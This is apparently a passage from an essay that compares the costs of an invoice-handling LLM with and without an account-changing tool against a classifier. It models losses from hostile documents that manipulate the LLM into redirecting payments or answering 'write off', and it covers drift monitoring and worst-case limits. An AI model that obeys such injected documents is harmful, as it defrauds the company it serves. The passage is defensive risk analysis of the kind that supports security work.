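With 10 hostile documents a month, the LLM's ordinary errors cost €6,000 and its expected fraud losses are €2,500. The classifier's ordinary errors cost €10,000, and hostile documents add €40.

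| System | 10 hostile documents | 100 hostile documents |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with the account-changing tool | €8,500 | €31,000 |
| Classifier | €10,040 | €10,400 |
| LLM without the tool | €6,001 | €6,010 |

If the company considered only the first two rows, its choice would depend on the number of attacks. The costs are equal when

$$6{,}000 + 250H = 10{,}000 + 4H,$$

or at about 16 hostile documents a month. Below that the LLM is cheaper, and above it the classifier is.

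Comparing the unrestricted LLM with the classifier is misleading because they differ in both model and privileges. The third row shows that only the change in privileges saves money. With 10 hostile documents, removing the LLM's tool saves about €2,500 a month. Replacing the restricted LLM with the classifier then adds about €4,000 to the monthly cost, because the classifier misplaces more honest mail.

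Restricting the LLM also means that a clerk has to handle the requests to change supplier details. At €30 an hour, the 17 hours of work a month estimated earlier would cost about €500. The classifier would need the same clerk, so the restricted LLM is still €4,000 cheaper than the classifier. But compared with the LLM that has the tool, the restricted LLM now saves €2,000 at 10 hostile documents, down from €2,500.

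The clerk must also be hard to deceive. If more than 0.4% of those 10 hostile documents led the clerk to approve a theft, the extra fraud would cancel the €2,000 saving. A clerk who checks requests only by reading them could easily exceed that rate, so the saving depends on the phone call to the merchant.

### When drift removes the advantage

Suppose the restricted LLM's error rate rises from 3% to 5% without any attack. Its ordinary errors now cost €10,000 a month, and its €4,000 advantage over the classifier almost disappears. The account records are as safe as before.

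The company shouldn't switch to the classifier automatically, because the right response depends on the cause. If the provider altered the LLM, the classifier's error rate is still 5%, and an older version of the LLM might do better than either. If suppliers adopted a new invoice layout, the classifier may have become worse too. At an error rate of 8%, it would cost €16,000 before any attacks. The company therefore needs to test the candidates on recent mail instead of relying on the results from its last comparison.

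The company can still decide in advance when to start that test. For example, clerks could label 540 random messages each month, and 23 or more errors could trigger the test. If the LLM's true error rate were still 3%, chance would cause a false alarm in about 6% of months. If the rate had risen to 5%, the company would notice in the first month about 80% of the time. A single payment to an unverified account should trigger a stricter response, such as stopping all automatic payments the same day.

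Zhou recommends rerunning the regression tests whenever the operator changes the model, template or retrieval system, or makes a major update to the documents. The company should also set stopping criteria before a trial with real users, because a manager who has spent months installing the LLM will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### What if nobody can estimate the attack rate?

The company doesn't know $H$ or $p$, so an expected cost of €8,500 is far less precise than it looks. If one hostile message arrived every 15 months, the rate suggested by the Brazilian court's filings, the company would lose an average of about €17 a month to fraud using the LLM with the tool. If 100 arrived every month, it would lose an average of €25,000 a month.

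The objection is right about the LLM with the tool, but a limit on the worst loss doesn't depend on either number. Without the tool, a hostile document can at most end up in the wrong queue, which costs €20. If all 100 hostile documents succeeded, they would add €2,000, for a total of €8,000, still less than the classifier's €10,400. Even if the LLM misrouted every hostile document and the classifier misrouted only 20%, the restricted LLM would cost less with fewer than 250 hostile documents a month.

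The limit applies to each document, so someone who sent thousands of hostile e-mails could still do expensive damage. The company can reduce that risk by capping how many messages it processes from each sender. The €20 figure also has to be right. If a misplaced legal notice could cost €30,000, legal notices need their own check.

A worst-case limit can't settle every choice by itself, because almost any payment system has some terrible possible outcome, and a company that avoided all of them couldn't make any payments. The company has to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, and for that it still seems to need an attack rate.

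A break-even calculation makes this easier. The clerk costs €500 a month and a theft costs €50,000. If the clerk prevents every theft, keeping the LLM saves money only if it would cause less than one theft every 100 months, or just over eight years. The company needs good evidence that the rate is below that level, but it doesn't need to know the actual rate.

The company's own records are unlikely to provide that evidence. If thefts occur independently at a constant average rate, two years without one are compatible with an average of one every eight months, at 95% confidence. The company would need about 25 years without a theft to show that the rate was below one every 100 months. The rate also won't stay constant. David C notes that attackers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. If attacks on LLMs follow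 a similar pattern, an early period without thefts will be a poor guide to later years.

NIST asks organisations to document the risks they can't measure and to consider how to track them. That is better than recording a guessed attack rate that may later be mistaken for a measurement. The fictional company should take away the tool even though it doesn't know how many thieves are writing to it, because the precaution is small and the possible loss is large.

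### Conditions that favour replacement

Replacement is more attractive when the task has a short, stable list of answers and the company already has thousands of labelled examples. If a classifier got only 2.5% of the fictional company's documents wrong, its ordinary errors would cost €5,000 a month, €1,000 less than the restricted LLM's. Lower running costs could also matter to a company that processes millions of messages. A company that must reproduce last year's decisions also has good reason to prefer a model it can store unchanged.

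When someone can state the task exactly, as with the list of invoices more than 30 days late, the company should use ordinary software instead of either model.

Restricting an LLM's outputs works badly when one of the permitted outputs is what the attacker wants. Suppose an LLM decides which disputed invoices a company should write off, and it can only answer "write off" or "pursue". A customer who owes €40,000 only has to manipulate it into answering "write off". The company could let the LLM write off at most €200 per invoice and €2,000 a month in total, and send anything above those limits to a person. A classifier used in place of the LLM would need the same limits. If the remaining risk were still more than the company could accept, people should make all the decisions.

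An LLM is hardest to replace when the task requires open-ended reading. Suppose the paper merchant writes that it will accept half the disputed amount now if the company returns three damaged pallets, provided that the April discount still applies. A classifier can put the letter in the queue for disputed invoices, but it can't extract the terms of the offer. The company could train separate classifiers to detect partial payments, returned goods, discounts and other terms. Labelling 5,000 messages for each of ten classifiers, at a minute per label, would take clerks 833 hours, and the classifiers would still miss any condition they hadn't been trained to detect.

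Clerks could read the letters in full instead. If the company receives 800 a month, and each takes six minutes to read in full or two minutes with a good summary, clerks would spend about 53 more hours a month without the LLM. At €30 an hour, that is €1,600. The company might accept the extra cost for disputes over large sums and keep the LLM for the rest, where a misleading summary can do less damage.
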